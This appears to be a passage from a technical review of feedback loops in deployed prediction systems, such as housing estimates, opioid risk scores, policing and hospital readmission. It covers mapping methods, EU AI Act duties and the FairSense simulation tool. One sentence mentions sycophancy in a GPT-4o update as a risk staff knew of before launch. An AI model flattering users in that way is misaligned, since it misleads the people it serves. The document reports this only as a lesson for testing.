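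However, Fu, Jin and Liu found that the loop fades because each stage passes on only part of a change. Suppose an estimate is $10,000 too high, which raises the sale price by $4,000, and Zillow then raises its estimates of similar homes by half of that. The error is $2,000 in the next round and $400 in the one after. In the theory of performative prediction, retraining converges under this kind of weak response. Fu, Jin and Liu also checked for fading after the US declaration of a national emergency in March 2020, which suddenly disturbed the housing market, and found that the disturbance faded within a few months.

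This is good evidence against the runaway loop in Khritankov's simulation, at least for a site whose users have other information about prices. It is less informative about permanent errors. If an algorithm always undervalues homes with a certain kind of renovation, it repeats the mistake with each such home, so the error doesn't fade.

Individual estimates can still cost people money. *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market*, a dissertation, found that sellers with an inflated Zestimate ask too much, then on average cut the price by 2% and take three days longer to sell. They still end up with more than sellers of similar homes whose Zestimates are too low. They are also more likely to withdraw the home from sale, which leaves the algorithm no sale price to learn from, a version of the selective labels problem. By contrast, NYU Stern's *Zillow’s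 Zestimate* reports that the estimates raise sellers' profits by 4.36%, mainly because sellers who are more certain of a home's value can hold out for a better offer.

### Opioid scores and prescription monitoring

NarxCare affects more serious decisions, but there is much less evidence about it. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the 54 American prescription monitoring programmes have adopted it. Yet Buonora and colleagues (2023) wrote that it was unclear exactly how clinicians use its scores. The loop that Biswas and colleagues described requires several conditions to hold at once, and some have much better support than others.

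| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Patients in more pain get higher scores than their real risk justifies | A study found this association |
| Filling prescriptions from more doctors and pharmacies raises the score | The product's manual shows it |
| A high score leads to a refusal | Patients' accounts, and surveys about other monitoring systems |
| A refusal leads to more pharmacies, untreated pain or illegal drugs | Associations, in a population with no risk score |

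The association in the first row comes from Cochran and colleagues, whose work appears in Drug Policy Facts' *Concerns Regarding Unregulated Clinical Decision Support Software*. Patients with more severe pain were among the most likely to have a falsely high Narx Score. The feedback loop could explain this if doctors undertreated these patients and they sought treatment elsewhere. But people in severe pain also need more prescriptions, which would raise their scores even if every doctor treated them properly.

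The most direct evidence of refusals is a patient's story. In Marketplace's *Artificial intelligence may influence whether you can get pain medication* (2023), a woman awaiting a scan before a hip replacement recalled hearing that her Narx Score was too high for her to have any narcotics. In *What influences Australian pharmacists' decisions to supply opioids?*, 598 pharmacists estimated how often they had refused to supply a drug because of an alert from a monitoring system. Their average estimates ranged from 3.5% of the time in Western Australia to 16.2% in Victoria. These figures rely on pharmacists' recollections, and some of the refusals may have prevented an overdose.

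Refusals also happen without a score. *Prescription denied* (2026) examined 95 directory listings for pharmacies in Fresno, California, that were supposed to serve patients on the state's public insurance. In 46 cases, the pharmacy refused to dispense controlled drugs to new patients on that insurance. Someone looking for a pharmacy there may have to try several. A patient who then fills prescriptions at more than one will get a higher Narx Score even if no one refused because of the score, so this part of the rise would be drift.

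*Denial of prescription pain medication among people who use drugs* followed 1,168 people in Vancouver who had asked for pain medication. They reported a refusal in 21.7% of the six-month periods. In those periods, the odds of managing pain on their own were about two and a half times as high as in periods without a refusal, and the odds of a non-fatal overdose were 51% higher. This fits the last step of the loop, but an overdose can also lead a doctor to refuse medication, so the overdoses may have caused the refusals.

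The feedback loop in the motivating example is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies followed the same patients from a high score to a refusal and then to a higher score.

State-level studies measure harm more directly, but they can't separate the score's effect from that of the rest of a monitoring programme, and their results conflict. Avilova (2021) found that the volume of opioids and deaths from prescription opioids both fell after prescribers got access to monitoring data. Joshi, Jent and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Laws*, found that laws requiring clinicians to check the data were associated with more overdose deaths, especially among Black and Hispanic people. Both findings could be right if some patients who lose a prescription turn to illegal drugs, because deaths from those drugs would count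 as overdose deaths but not as prescription opioid deaths.

The best experiment on an opioid score comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Its system, STORM, predicts a patient's risk of an overdose or suicide-related event in the next year. At first, a team had to review the care of patients in the top 1% of predicted risk. The administration then extended the requirement to the top 5%, at a randomly chosen time for each medical centre. Strombotne, Legler and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, found that the required reviews reduced deaths from all causes. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, the reduction covered the 127 days after STORM identified a patient.

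High-risk patients with a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder were an important exception to the average result. The required review raised their odds of death, according to a further analysis of the trial described in AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients*. Subgroup analyses are more likely to produce chance results than a trial's main comparison, but this finding is a serious warning because clinicians may be most inclined to cut off these patients.

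STORM's results don't transfer easily to NarxCare, because several professionals reviewed each veteran with a high score, while a NarxCare user may have only the score and a few minutes to consider it. A randomised trial with a planned enrolment of 1,350 is closer to how NarxCare is used. According to a listing on Syfrah, the trial compares an overdose-risk flag in the patient's record, with and without prompts to the doctor, against usual care.

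### Police patrols

Ensign and colleagues found their runaway loop in a simulation based on an urn of coloured balls. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested the same kind of forecasting in Los Angeles and measured its effect on crime. On randomly chosen days, officers got a map from a model adapted from earthquake forecasting instead of one from a crime analyst. Patrols that used the model's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while those that used the analyst's had no significant effect. A patrol that deters crime leaves fewer incidents to record, which works against a runaway loop.

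Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) examined arrests from the Los Angeles experiment in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* The share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Police made more arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but not after adjusting for the higher crime rates there.

These results are less reassuring than they may seem. The analysts also worked from police records, so both maps could have had the same bias. The trial focused on burglary and car crime, which victims usually report themselves, whereas Ensign and colleagues simulated drug offences, which police mostly find by looking for them. Neither analysis tested whether incidents found by patrols led to later patrols on the same streets. Some of the researchers had also co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the software.

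Predictions about individuals have produced clearer signs of an effect on records. Chicago's police drew up a list of 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared them with similar people who weren't on the list. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police may have used the list to look for suspects. If so, those arrests would have counted as correct predictions for a model trained on arrests. People weren't put on the list at random, though, so they may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers couldn't see.

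### When predictions have strong effects

The search and school studies suggest that effects are strong when a prediction directly sets what people see or receive, and weak when staff can ignore it. A rough formula explains why:

```
effect of the prediction = change in the chance of acting × effect of acting
```

For a search ranking, the first term is 1 because showing the results in that order is the action. In a school, a high-risk label might raise a student's chance of getting a tutor by 20 percentage points. If tutoring raised the chance of graduating by 10 points, the label would raise it by only 2 points, and the Wisconsin study would almost certainly fail to detect an effect that small, even though the tutoring worked.

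Trials on missed medical appointments support this explanation. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that prediction alone changes attendance. But patients came more often when a high predicted risk led to a phone call. In one trial with 2,247 high-risk patients, calls cut missed appointments from 29.2% to 22.8%. In another, with about 5,800, the rate fell from 36% to 33%, and among Black patients from 42% to 36%. The predictions affected attendance because the clinics had arranged for staff to act on them, so human involvement doesn't by itself make an effect weak.

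Flagel adds that no study has compared reminders for high-risk patients with reminders for everyone, so these trials show that the calls work, but not that using predictions works better than calling patients without them. Studies with weaker designs also report much larger effects. A clinic network in the United Arab Emirates reported a 51% drop in missed appointments after it introduced a similar system, but it had no control group.

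STORM also suggests that predictions have more effect when there is an organised response to them. Its scores were available throughout the veterans' hospitals, and deaths fell when review became compulsory for more patients. The Georgia State advising programme, which raised graduation rates, also paired predictions with an organised response. Without one, predictions can go unused, as when caseworkers ignored their recommendations in the European jobseeker pilot.

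Sale prices respond to Zestimates even though buyers and sellers are free to ignore them, probably because sellers have few other sources of information and a lot of money at stake. Being free to ignore a prediction therefore weakens its effect only to the extent that people do ignore it.

Facebook and Instagram's ranking algorithms are also an exception, but in the other direction. They directly determine what users see, yet the experiment that Milli and colleagues cite found no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. People click on a search result within seconds of seeing it, whereas political attitudes have many causes and change slowly. Graduation also comes about four years after a student's last Wisconsin score. The difference between strong and weak effects may therefore be due as much to how remote the outcome is as to who makes the decision.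 To separate the two explanations, a team would have to vary whether staff must act on a score and measure both quick and slow outcomes.

Large changes after a system's launch can also have other causes. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced a risk score for defendants. But judges can depart from such scores, and the state was also moving away from cash bail. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of these tools are difficult to separate from those of the accompanying reforms.

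A weak average effect can still matter to someone who encounters the system repeatedly. If each doctor has only a 10% chance of refusing a patient because of a score, a patient who sees ten doctors has a 65% chance of at least one refusal, assuming the decisions are independent. The chance of refusal can also change while the model stays the same. Most states already require doctors and pharmacists to consult the monitoring system that displays NarxCare's scores, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. If a clinic also told its staff to refuse patients above a certain score, the score would become a decision threshold instead of advice, and evidence from when doctors could ignore it would no longer apply.

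## How can a team map possible loops before building, and must it?

Before building a system, a team can write down who will act on its predictions and what those actions might change, though it can't yet measure the effects. Requirements analysis, causal loop diagrams and system-theoretic process analysis help with this and need only pencil and paper. Engineers developed these methods for other purposes, long before most software contained machine learning.

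The same example can illustrate all three. Suppose a hospital wants a model to score each patient about to go home on their chance of an unplanned return within 30 days. If the score is 30% or more, a nurse will phone the patient within two days and arrange a clinic visit. The features include the number of admissions in the past year, the length of the current stay and the patient's answers about help at home. The hospital plans to retrain the model every year.

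### Listing assumptions about the world

Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, distinguished between a machine and the world it is meant to change. A *requirement* describes the world: fewer patients become so ill at home that they have to come back. A *specification* describes what the software does where it meets the world: it shows a score for every patient before discharge. The software can't reduce illness by itself, so the team also needs *assumptions* about the world, for example that nurses make the calls. Jackson's test is whether the assumptions and the specification together guarantee the requirement:

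```
assumptions + specification  =>  requirement
```

To find loops, the team can ask of each assumption whether it will still be true once people use the score.

| Assumption | How using the score could make it false |
|---|---|
| Nurses phone everyone who scores 30% or more | The list gets long and nurses start skipping names |
| Patients below 30% get the same care as before | Doctors take a low score as a reason to explain less at discharge |
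| Patients describe their help at home accurately | Patients who want a call play down the help they have |
| Past admissions show how ill a patient is | Successful calls prevent admissions, so a very ill patient can have few |

The third row adapts an example from Fybish and Susnjak, who suggest that patients might exaggerate their symptoms or their lack of support to get extra care.

Christian Kästner's 2025 textbook on building software with machine learning assumes that any of a model's predictions may be wrong. Its chapter *Planning for Mistakes* describes three ways a system can use a prediction. The hospital's system could book the clinic visit automatically, prompt a nurse to decide, or only sort the discharge list by risk. Automatic booking makes action almost certain, so it would strengthen any feedback loop. Prompts leave the decision to a nurse, but people who see too many of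 them start dismissing them.

The chapter also covers safeguards outside the model. A *guardrail* is an extra step that limits the damage from a bad prediction. The hospital could keep phoning anyone who needed calls after an earlier stay, whatever the new score. Another safeguard monitors the system's effects through an independent signal. On a driverless train, a sensor can detect that the carriage is leaning dangerously in a curve and apply the brakes, without checking the model's speed commands. The hospital could check death records, because a patient who dies at home never counts as a readmission.

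This approach is designed for wrong predictions, but a loop can also do harm when every prediction is right, as in the case of the courier's loan. The team should therefore also ask what would happen if the model were accurate and everyone acted on its predictions.

### Drawing causal loop diagrams

A *causal loop diagram* shows quantities joined by arrows from cause to effect. A plus sign on an arrow means that raising the cause makes the effect higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus sign means that it makes the effect lower. To classify a loop, the team counts the minus signs. With an even number, including zero, the loop is self-reinforcing. With an odd number, it is stabilising. The readmission score could create at least three loops:

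```
A. score -(+)-> calls -(−)-> readmissions
   -(+)-> admissions in past year -(+)-> score

B. early score -(+)-> length of stay -(+)-> final score

C. patients flagged -(+)-> calls -(−)-> minutes per call
   -(−)-> readmissions -(+)-> admissions in past year
   -(+)-> patients flagged
```

Loop A has one minus sign, so it is stabilising, but it could still hurt patients. Suppose the score is 20% plus six points for each admission in the past year. A patient with two admissions scores 32% and gets calls, which keep them out of hospital. Just over a year later, the patient comes in for an operation. Because the calls worked, the patient has no recent admissions on record, so they score 20% and get no call.

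Loop B arises if doctors can see an early version of the score during the stay and the model treats a long stay as a sign of severe illness. Doctors who see a low early score are more likely to send the patient home sooner, and the short stay then lowers the final score. The loop has no minus signs, so it is self-reinforcing, and patients who go home too soon would look the safest.

Loop C has two minus signs and is also self-reinforcing. When the model flags more patients, nurses have less time for each call, more patients relapse, and the model flags more patients the next time.

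Loops A and C work against each other, and the signs alone can't show which is stronger. An arrow's sign can also change. Suppose the nurses have 100 hours a month for calls. With 200 flagged patients, each gets 30 minutes, and if calls of that length prevent a readmission for 10% of patients, the nurses prevent 20. With 300 flagged patients, each gets 20 minutes. If those shorter calls help only 6%, the nurses prevent 18. Lowering the threshold would then reduce readmissions up to some point and increase them after it, which an arrow with a single sign can't represent. To compare the loops' strengths, the team would have to turn the diagram into a simulation.

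A team can also mark delays on the diagram, since they affect how long it has to watch for a loop. Loop B could appear within days, while loop A may take a year because the admission count covers a year. A three-month pilot could therefore miss loop A. To find missing arrows, the team can check the diagram against the five types of loop that Pagan and colleagues describe.

### Looking for unsafe actions

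*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, is a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for systems such as aircraft. It looks for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back to each controller.
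3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why someone might take that unsafe action.

For the hospital, a loss would be a death or serious illness that follow-up could have prevented. The hazard is a high-risk patient at home with nobody checking on them. The nurse controls the calls, and the data team controls the model. Step three is to ask the same four questions about every action.

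| How the action could be unsafe | Phoning a patient | Retraining the model |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | Earlier calls kept the patient's admission count low, so nobody phones | The hospital ends its calls, but the team keeps a model that learned from patients who got them |
| It happens and creates a hazard | Calls to patients who don't need them leave less time for those who do | The model learns that patients are safe when in fact calls had protected them |
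| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The nurse phones on day ten, after the patient has relapsed | The team retrains before the latest patients' 30 days are over and counts them all as successes |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The nurse ends follow-up after one good call | Doesn't apply to a one-off action |

Step four often reveals that a controller misunderstands the situation, which STPA calls a flawed *process model*. A nurse may read a score of 15% as meaning that a patient is safe without a call. But if the team trained the model on patients who got calls, 15% may be the risk with a call. This misunderstanding can occur even when the nurse follows procedure and the software works correctly. Displaying the treatment that each score assumes would help.

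STPA has an advantage over the other two methods for machine learning because it treats the data team as a controller inside the system, so retraining and moving the threshold get the same scrutiny as a nurse's decision. But STPA takes time. With five controllers and four actions each, a team would have 80 questions to answer, four per action, before starting step four.

All three methods depend on what the participants know. Even Biswas and colleagues' description of the NarxCare loop was wrong about some of the inputs and about the effect of a refusal. If nobody checks the map against the real data flow, the team could guard against the wrong loop.

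### Ranking systems by strength and impact

An organisation with many models also has to decide which ones deserve this much work. Fybish and Susnjak propose a matrix for rating each model as low, medium or high on two scales. *Performativity strength* is how much using the model changes the data later used to train or evaluate it. At the low level the change is negligible, at the medium level it is noticeable but the system stays mostly stable, and at the high level outcomes depend heavily on the prediction. *Performativity impact* is how much the consequences of that influence matter, whether good or bad. They are minor or short-lived at the low level, widespread but not critical at the medium level, and broad and systemic at the high level.

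Impact here means how much a prediction changes what it predicts, not how important the prediction is. A hurricane forecast can save many lives, but Fybish and Susnjak rate its performative impact as negligible because it doesn't change the hurricane. They give an example and a possible response for each of the nine cells.

| Strength | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
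| Low | Earthquake aftershocks: monitor for ordinary drift | Shop stock: retrain automatically, with tighter monitoring | One-time market exploit: redesign by hand |
| Medium | Music recommendations: retrain repeatedly | Online shop recommendations: optimise for long-term value | Bail risk scores: avoid plain retraining and sample under-represented groups |
| High | Game characters: use learning methods that adapt to players | Surge pricing: look for an equilibrium | Credit scores: design for borrowers' financial health |

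They then group the responses into three zones. If strength is low and impact is low or medium, monitoring is enough. If strength is medium or high but impact is low, automated methods can manage the loop. High-impact systems need human governance, and their teams should avoid "black-box" retraining. The written definitions don't cover systems with medium impact and medium or high strength, such as online shop recommendations and surge pricing.

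The shop example shows how the matrix can mislead. A shop can't sell what it didn't stock, so its sales records can understate demand. Fybish and Susnjak don't account for this when they reason that automatic retraining is safe because outside factors drive demand. Suppose customers want either 80 or 120 loaves a day, with equal probability, and the shop stocks the average that its model predicts. With 100 loaves, it sells 80 on slow days and 100 on busy ones, an average of 90. If it retrains on sales without correcting for empty shelves, its forecast falls to 90, then 85, then 82.5, and ends near 80, although average demand is still 100. The medium-impact rating is also doubtful, because it rests on the cost of wrong forecasts, which isn't a performative effect under Fybish and Susnjak's own definition.

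Fybish and Susnjak call the placement of a system in a cell "a subjective assessment" and don't report testing whether different people choose the same cell. The choice can change the advice, even between neighbouring cells. They use hospital readmission as a running example but don't place it in the matrix. One reviewer might rate the readmission score medium for both strength and impact, which belongs to no zone. Another might argue that a missed call can lead to a death, rate the impact as high and rule out automatic retraining. The matrix is probably most useful for getting reviewers to explain such disagreements.

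### Writing down what the team expects

Teams can easily forget a map of possible loops after release unless it becomes part of the system's documentation. The best-known format for documenting models is the *model card*, which researchers at Google proposed in 2019. It describes a model's purpose, data and performance, usually including performance for different groups of people. A card can be accurate at release and still omit how the model will change its surroundings.

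Reward Reports are meant to fill this gap. Gilbert and colleagues set out the format in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In reinforcement learning, a system acts, observes the result and adjusts. But *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) argues that it is useful to view other systems the same way if they take in data from their environment to serve a goal their designers set. The readmission score fits this description, even though it's an ordinary prediction model that the hospital retrains once a year.

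A Reward Report has six sections. An early version in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) includes these four:

- **System details:** who is developing the system, and when they deploy it.
- **Optimisation intent:** the goal, the performance measures, separate measures for oversight, and the ways the system could fail.
- **Institutional interface:** the agencies and other people involved, and how someone can challenge a result.
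- **Implementation:** the reward, the algorithm, the environment and the flow of data.

The format also has an evaluation section and a maintenance section, where designers log every change to the system. Before release, designers state what they expect, and they keep assessing performance afterwards. A model card could include the same information, but its usual headings don't cover it.

The team might write in the hospital's report that the model will flag 2,000 patients a year with an average risk of 35%, so 700 would return without calls. If the team expects calls to prevent a fifth of these returns, it should also record the expected total of 560. Otherwise, someone might later see 560 returns, decide that the model overestimates risk and retrain it. If 700 patients return, the team should first check whether the nurses are phoning. The hospital would still need a comparison group to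 tell whether the calls worked, because 560 patients could also return if the calls did nothing and the model had overestimated the risk.

Companies may also have a legal reason not to be candid. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* links one kind of feedback risk to liability law, where courts can ask whether a harm was foreseeable. A written description of a loop would help show that the team had foreseen it, which could encourage a company to fix the loop or to leave it out of the report.

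### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a legal duty on feedback loops. Article 15(4) applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must eliminate the risk that possibly biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as they can. They must also address any such loops with appropriate measures. The article doesn't require any kind of map, but a developer would find it hard to comply without knowing where the loops might be.

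Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the duty in Article 15(4) as aimed at systems that learn online, meaning that they update themselves from new data during use. The article's wording therefore seems to leave out loops like NarxCare's, where the formula stays fixed and the system's outputs affect its later inputs. It may also leave out the lender who correctly refuses the courier, because that prediction isn't biased. A team that retrains its model offline may still have to deal with loops under Article 15(1), which requires every high-risk system to be accurate and robust throughout its life.

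A system can count as high-risk under the Act either because its use is listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, or through product law. For the product law route, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that the system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that the law must require an outside body to assess the product. The draft also counts unstable performance and drift among the failures that can make a component relevant to safety. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that medical device law is on the list of product laws. The readmission score would probably qualify if it guides the care of individual patients, but perhaps not if the hospital uses it only to plan beds.

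These high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed Article 15 but did not otherwise change it.

| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

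The regulation made other changes that affect the duty:

- **Systems already on the market.** The high-risk rules will cover systems released before these dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended article doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a change of design, which matters a lot for a model that keeps learning.
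- **Medical devices and some other products.** The Commission can limit requirements, including those in Article 15, where product law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.
- **Sensitive data.** Organisations outside the original rule may now use data such as ethnicity to look for harmful bias, under strict conditions. The regulation mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs as a particular reason, but it doesn't oblige anyone to check.
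- **Monitoring after release.** The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Technical standards might eventually define what counts as an appropriate measure. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that by July 2026 the European committee had published a standard on quality management, but its standards on risk management, bias and datasets were still drafts. A draft on accuracy and robustness looks the most relevant to Article 15. ISS, Serbia's standards body, lists it as part 2 of prEN 18229 and records that comments closed in January 2026, while the Luxembourg sheet gives transparency as the subject of part 2. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard has legal weight only after the Commission has reviewed it and had it listed in the EU's Official Journal. Developers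 who follow a listed standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

Health regulators have published related guidance, but it is less specific about loops. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator issued ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The last is to monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining, including bias and drift. The FDA also lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes to a model, with an assessment of the risks. A loop map would fit into that assessment, though the principles don't call for one.

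### Do teams do this, and does it help?

There is little evidence on whether teams map loops. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works on performative prediction and found that researchers had demonstrated many of the proposed algorithms only on theoretical models or synthetic data. They call for case studies and for more research on governance. They searched for the term "performative prediction", so they could have missed studies that look at software teams but use other terms. No developer has had to comply with the European duty yet, so it can't provide evidence either.

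Knowing about a risk isn't enough. OpenAI's staff were aware of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so a map of possible loops would have helped only if someone had used it to write a test whose failure could stop the launch.

In the Kenya experiment, people's on-paper predictions of responses matched the measured costs only weakly. The researchers estimate that the predictions were still good enough to improve the income rule, but not the intelligence rule. Choosing which features to distrust may need less precision than forecasting how far people will change them. If so, a rough map is worth drawing even when its numbers are poor.

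## What can a simulation show before deployment?

To turn a loop diagram into a simulation, a team has to assign a number to every arrow, and before release most of those numbers are guesses. FairSense, a tool by She and colleagues, runs a simulation with many different guesses and ranks the guesses by how much they change the result. It looks for unfairness that grows over time in models that learn from tables of records, such as credit histories.

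### How FairSense works

The team first lists the parameters that could vary. *System parameters* are choices the team controls, and *environment parameters* describe how people and institutions respond. For the hospital's readmission score, the 30% threshold is a system parameter, and the share of relapses that a short phone call prevents is an environment parameter. The team then chooses a few possible values for each parameter. A *configuration* assigns one value to each parameter.

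FairSense then simulates each configuration over many time steps. It follows the framework of Biswas and colleagues, except that chance now affects how the population changes and whom the system sees next. Two runs of one configuration can therefore differ, so FairSense repeats each configuration until the average is stable:

```
1.96 × standard deviation / ( mean × √runs )  <  0.05
```

A team can run a simulation enough times that the average result is probably within 5% of its true value in the simulation. This takes 16 runs if the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, and 385 if it is half the mean. More runs reduce only the random error inside the simulation. If a default actually lowers a borrower's score by 100 points and the team assumed 20, more runs will make the average more precise but won't correct that mistake.

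Every run gets a score for long-term unfairness. The *maximum increase* is the highest unfairness during the run minus the unfairness at the start. The *average increase* is the average unfairness minus the starting value. If the gap between two groups' approval rates is 4 percentage points at first, then 6, 11 and 7, the maximum increase is 7 points and the average increase is 3.

The next step is *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much each parameter affects the unfairness score. FairSense fits a linear regression that predicts the score from each parameter and each pair of parameters, because the effect of one may depend on another. It then ranks the terms by the share of the scores' variance each explains. FairSense classifies 1% as a small effect, 6% as medium and 14% as large.

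Running every configuration can take too long. Ten yes-or-no parameters already give 1,024 configurations. Software testers have the same problem, and FairSense borrows their solution, a *covering array*. This is a selection of configurations in which every pair of values appears together at least once. With three yes-or-no parameters, four of the eight configurations are enough:

| Configuration | A | B | C |
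|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

For ten yes-or-no parameters, 12 configurations cover every pair. A stricter array covers every combination of three values.

### Lending, opioids and policing

She and colleagues tried FairSense on three cases.

| Case | Configurations | Runs | Most influential parameter | Share of variance |
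|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | 6,844 | Lending policy | 77% |
| Opioid scoring | 168 | 1,780 | Type of model | 97% |
| Policing | 105 | 2,304 | Discovery rate outside hotspots | 69% |

The lending case compares a bank that only maximises profit with one that must also meet equal opportunity (equal approval rates among people who would repay). The environment parameters include how many points a borrower gains by repaying and loses by defaulting. The approval gap between black and white applicants grew less under the profit-maximising bank, where its maximum increase was about 2.5 percentage points smaller, according to the regression estimate. The parameter for the bank's own gains and losses, alone and in combination with the policy, explained another 17% of the variance.

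In the opioid-scoring case, the team could choose between two models, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network, and among seven thresholds at which a doctor acts on the score. Unfairness was the gap between the average risk scores of men and women. This gap grew from 0.25 to 2.9 percentage points on average. Boosted trees made the maximum increase about 1.1 points larger. That effect is small, but it accounts for nearly all the variance because the other parameters changed the gap even less.

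The doctor's threshold wasn't among the top five terms, the fifth of which explained only 0.3% of the variance. The threshold could still matter to patients, because the measure compares the model's risk scores and doesn't count people left in pain. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 could produce similar score gaps but very different numbers of refusals. The result for model type doesn't transfer directly to NarxCare, because its overdose score comes from a logistic regression, which wasn't one of the two options.

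**Policing.** The simulated force sends extra patrols to the 50 locations with the highest forecasts. Police discover 80 to 100% of incidents in those hotspots and 20 to 50% elsewhere, depending on the configuration. Unfairness, a measure of how unevenly the hotspots fall across districts, rose on average from 0.7% to 21.5%. The increase was smaller when police discovered a larger share of incidents outside the hotspots, so the researchers suggest that sending some officers to other areas might help.

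That inference is reasonable, but the simulations didn't test it. Every policing configuration used the same forecasting model and the same 50 hotspots, so only the environment varied. The results could be used to rank assumptions about how police discover crime, but not to decide which design a police force should choose.

She and colleagues also looked for trade-offs between fairness and usefulness by identifying *Pareto-optimal* configurations, those where no other configuration improves one without worsening the other. In lending, one configuration did very well on both profit and the maximum increase in the approval gap, but profit conflicted with keeping the groups' credit scores close together. In opioid scoring, they found no significant conflict between any two measures. In policing, configurations with more evenly spread hotspots led to fewer discovered incidents. But the policing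 configurations differ only in their assumptions about the world, so a police force can't choose among them.

Covering arrays saved a lot of work:

| Case | All configurations | Every pair covered | Every triple covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 (2.3 hours) | 33 (6 minutes) | 135 (24 minutes) |
| Opioid scoring | 168 (3.9 hours) | 28 (39 minutes) | 85 (2 hours) |
| Policing | 105 (119 hours) | 35 (40 hours) | 105, so no saving |

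The smaller selections gave similar rankings. Covering pairs put two statistically significant terms in the same order as the full analysis about 89% of the time in lending, 81% in opioid scoring and always in policing. A few differences in order matter little when one parameter explains 97% of the variance, but they would matter more if several parameters had similar effects.

### When a system starts out unfair

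Both unfairness scores subtract the starting value, so a system that begins very unfair and stays that way gets a good score. Suppose two banks have these gaps in approval rates, in percentage points:

| Bank | Gap at the start | Largest gap | Maximum increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | 30 | 31 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The first bank scores better, although its smallest gap is more than three times the second bank's largest.

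In their main lending result, she and her colleagues conclude that the profit-maximising bank is fairer than the equal-opportunity bank, but their regression shows only that the profit-maximising bank's approval gap grew less. For the equal-opportunity bank, the growth depended on the bank's gains and losses and on how far a default lowered a credit score. For the profit-maximising bank, those effects almost vanished, so the gap grew by about the same amount whatever the assumptions. That gap may have been small or large throughout, and the regression result is consistent with either.

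Subtracting the starting value makes sense for finding loops, because it separates what the loop added from what was already there. A team choosing between policies also needs to see the gap itself. FairSense lets developers add other measures, such as how often a system breaks a fairness limit. The first bank in the table would break a 10-point limit at every step, while the second would never break it.

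An earlier study compared the same two kinds of bank using ML-fairness-gym, a set of simple simulated worlds for testing decision systems over many steps, which D'Amour and colleagues at Google released in 2020. Srinivasan (2020), a member of the team, reports in *ML-fairness-gym* that the equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group. More of the group's members then defaulted, and the credit gap grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank, but the group also received significantly more loans. Srinivasan notes that either bank could count as better for the group, depending on whether one looks at credit scores or loans.

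D'Amour and colleagues also found that a bank can fail a fairness test overall even if it passes at every step. For example, a bank could pass each year by approving 50% of creditworthy applicants in each group in the first year and 90% in the second.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants, first year | 100 | 300 |
| Approved | 50 | 150 |
| Creditworthy applicants, second year | 300 | 100 |
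| Approved | 270 | 90 |
| Approval rate over both years | 80% | 60% |

The rates are equal each year, but more of group B applied in the strict year. A test on one year's records would miss the difference. More generally, according to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of research on long-term fairness is that enforcing fairness in each round may not produce it over the whole period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group.

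### Does the simulated world resemble the real one?

She and colleagues compared their simulation results with earlier models, not with real outcomes. They point out that a full check against real outcomes would require deploying a system in every configuration, including ones likely to hurt people. Their lending result fits the finding of Liu and colleagues (2018) that a fairness rule can backfire, and their policing result fits the urn model of Ensign and colleagues. They found no earlier study of long-term fairness in opioid scoring to compare with.

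This agreement is weak confirmation. The lending studies use the same credit data and both assume that a default lowers a borrower's score more than a repayment raises it. The policing studies both assume that police discover more crime where they patrol. If such an assumption were wrong, the models that share it could all be wrong in the same way. The lending studies also agree less closely than the comparison suggests, since equal opportunity didn't lower the black group's expected score in the 2018 simulations.

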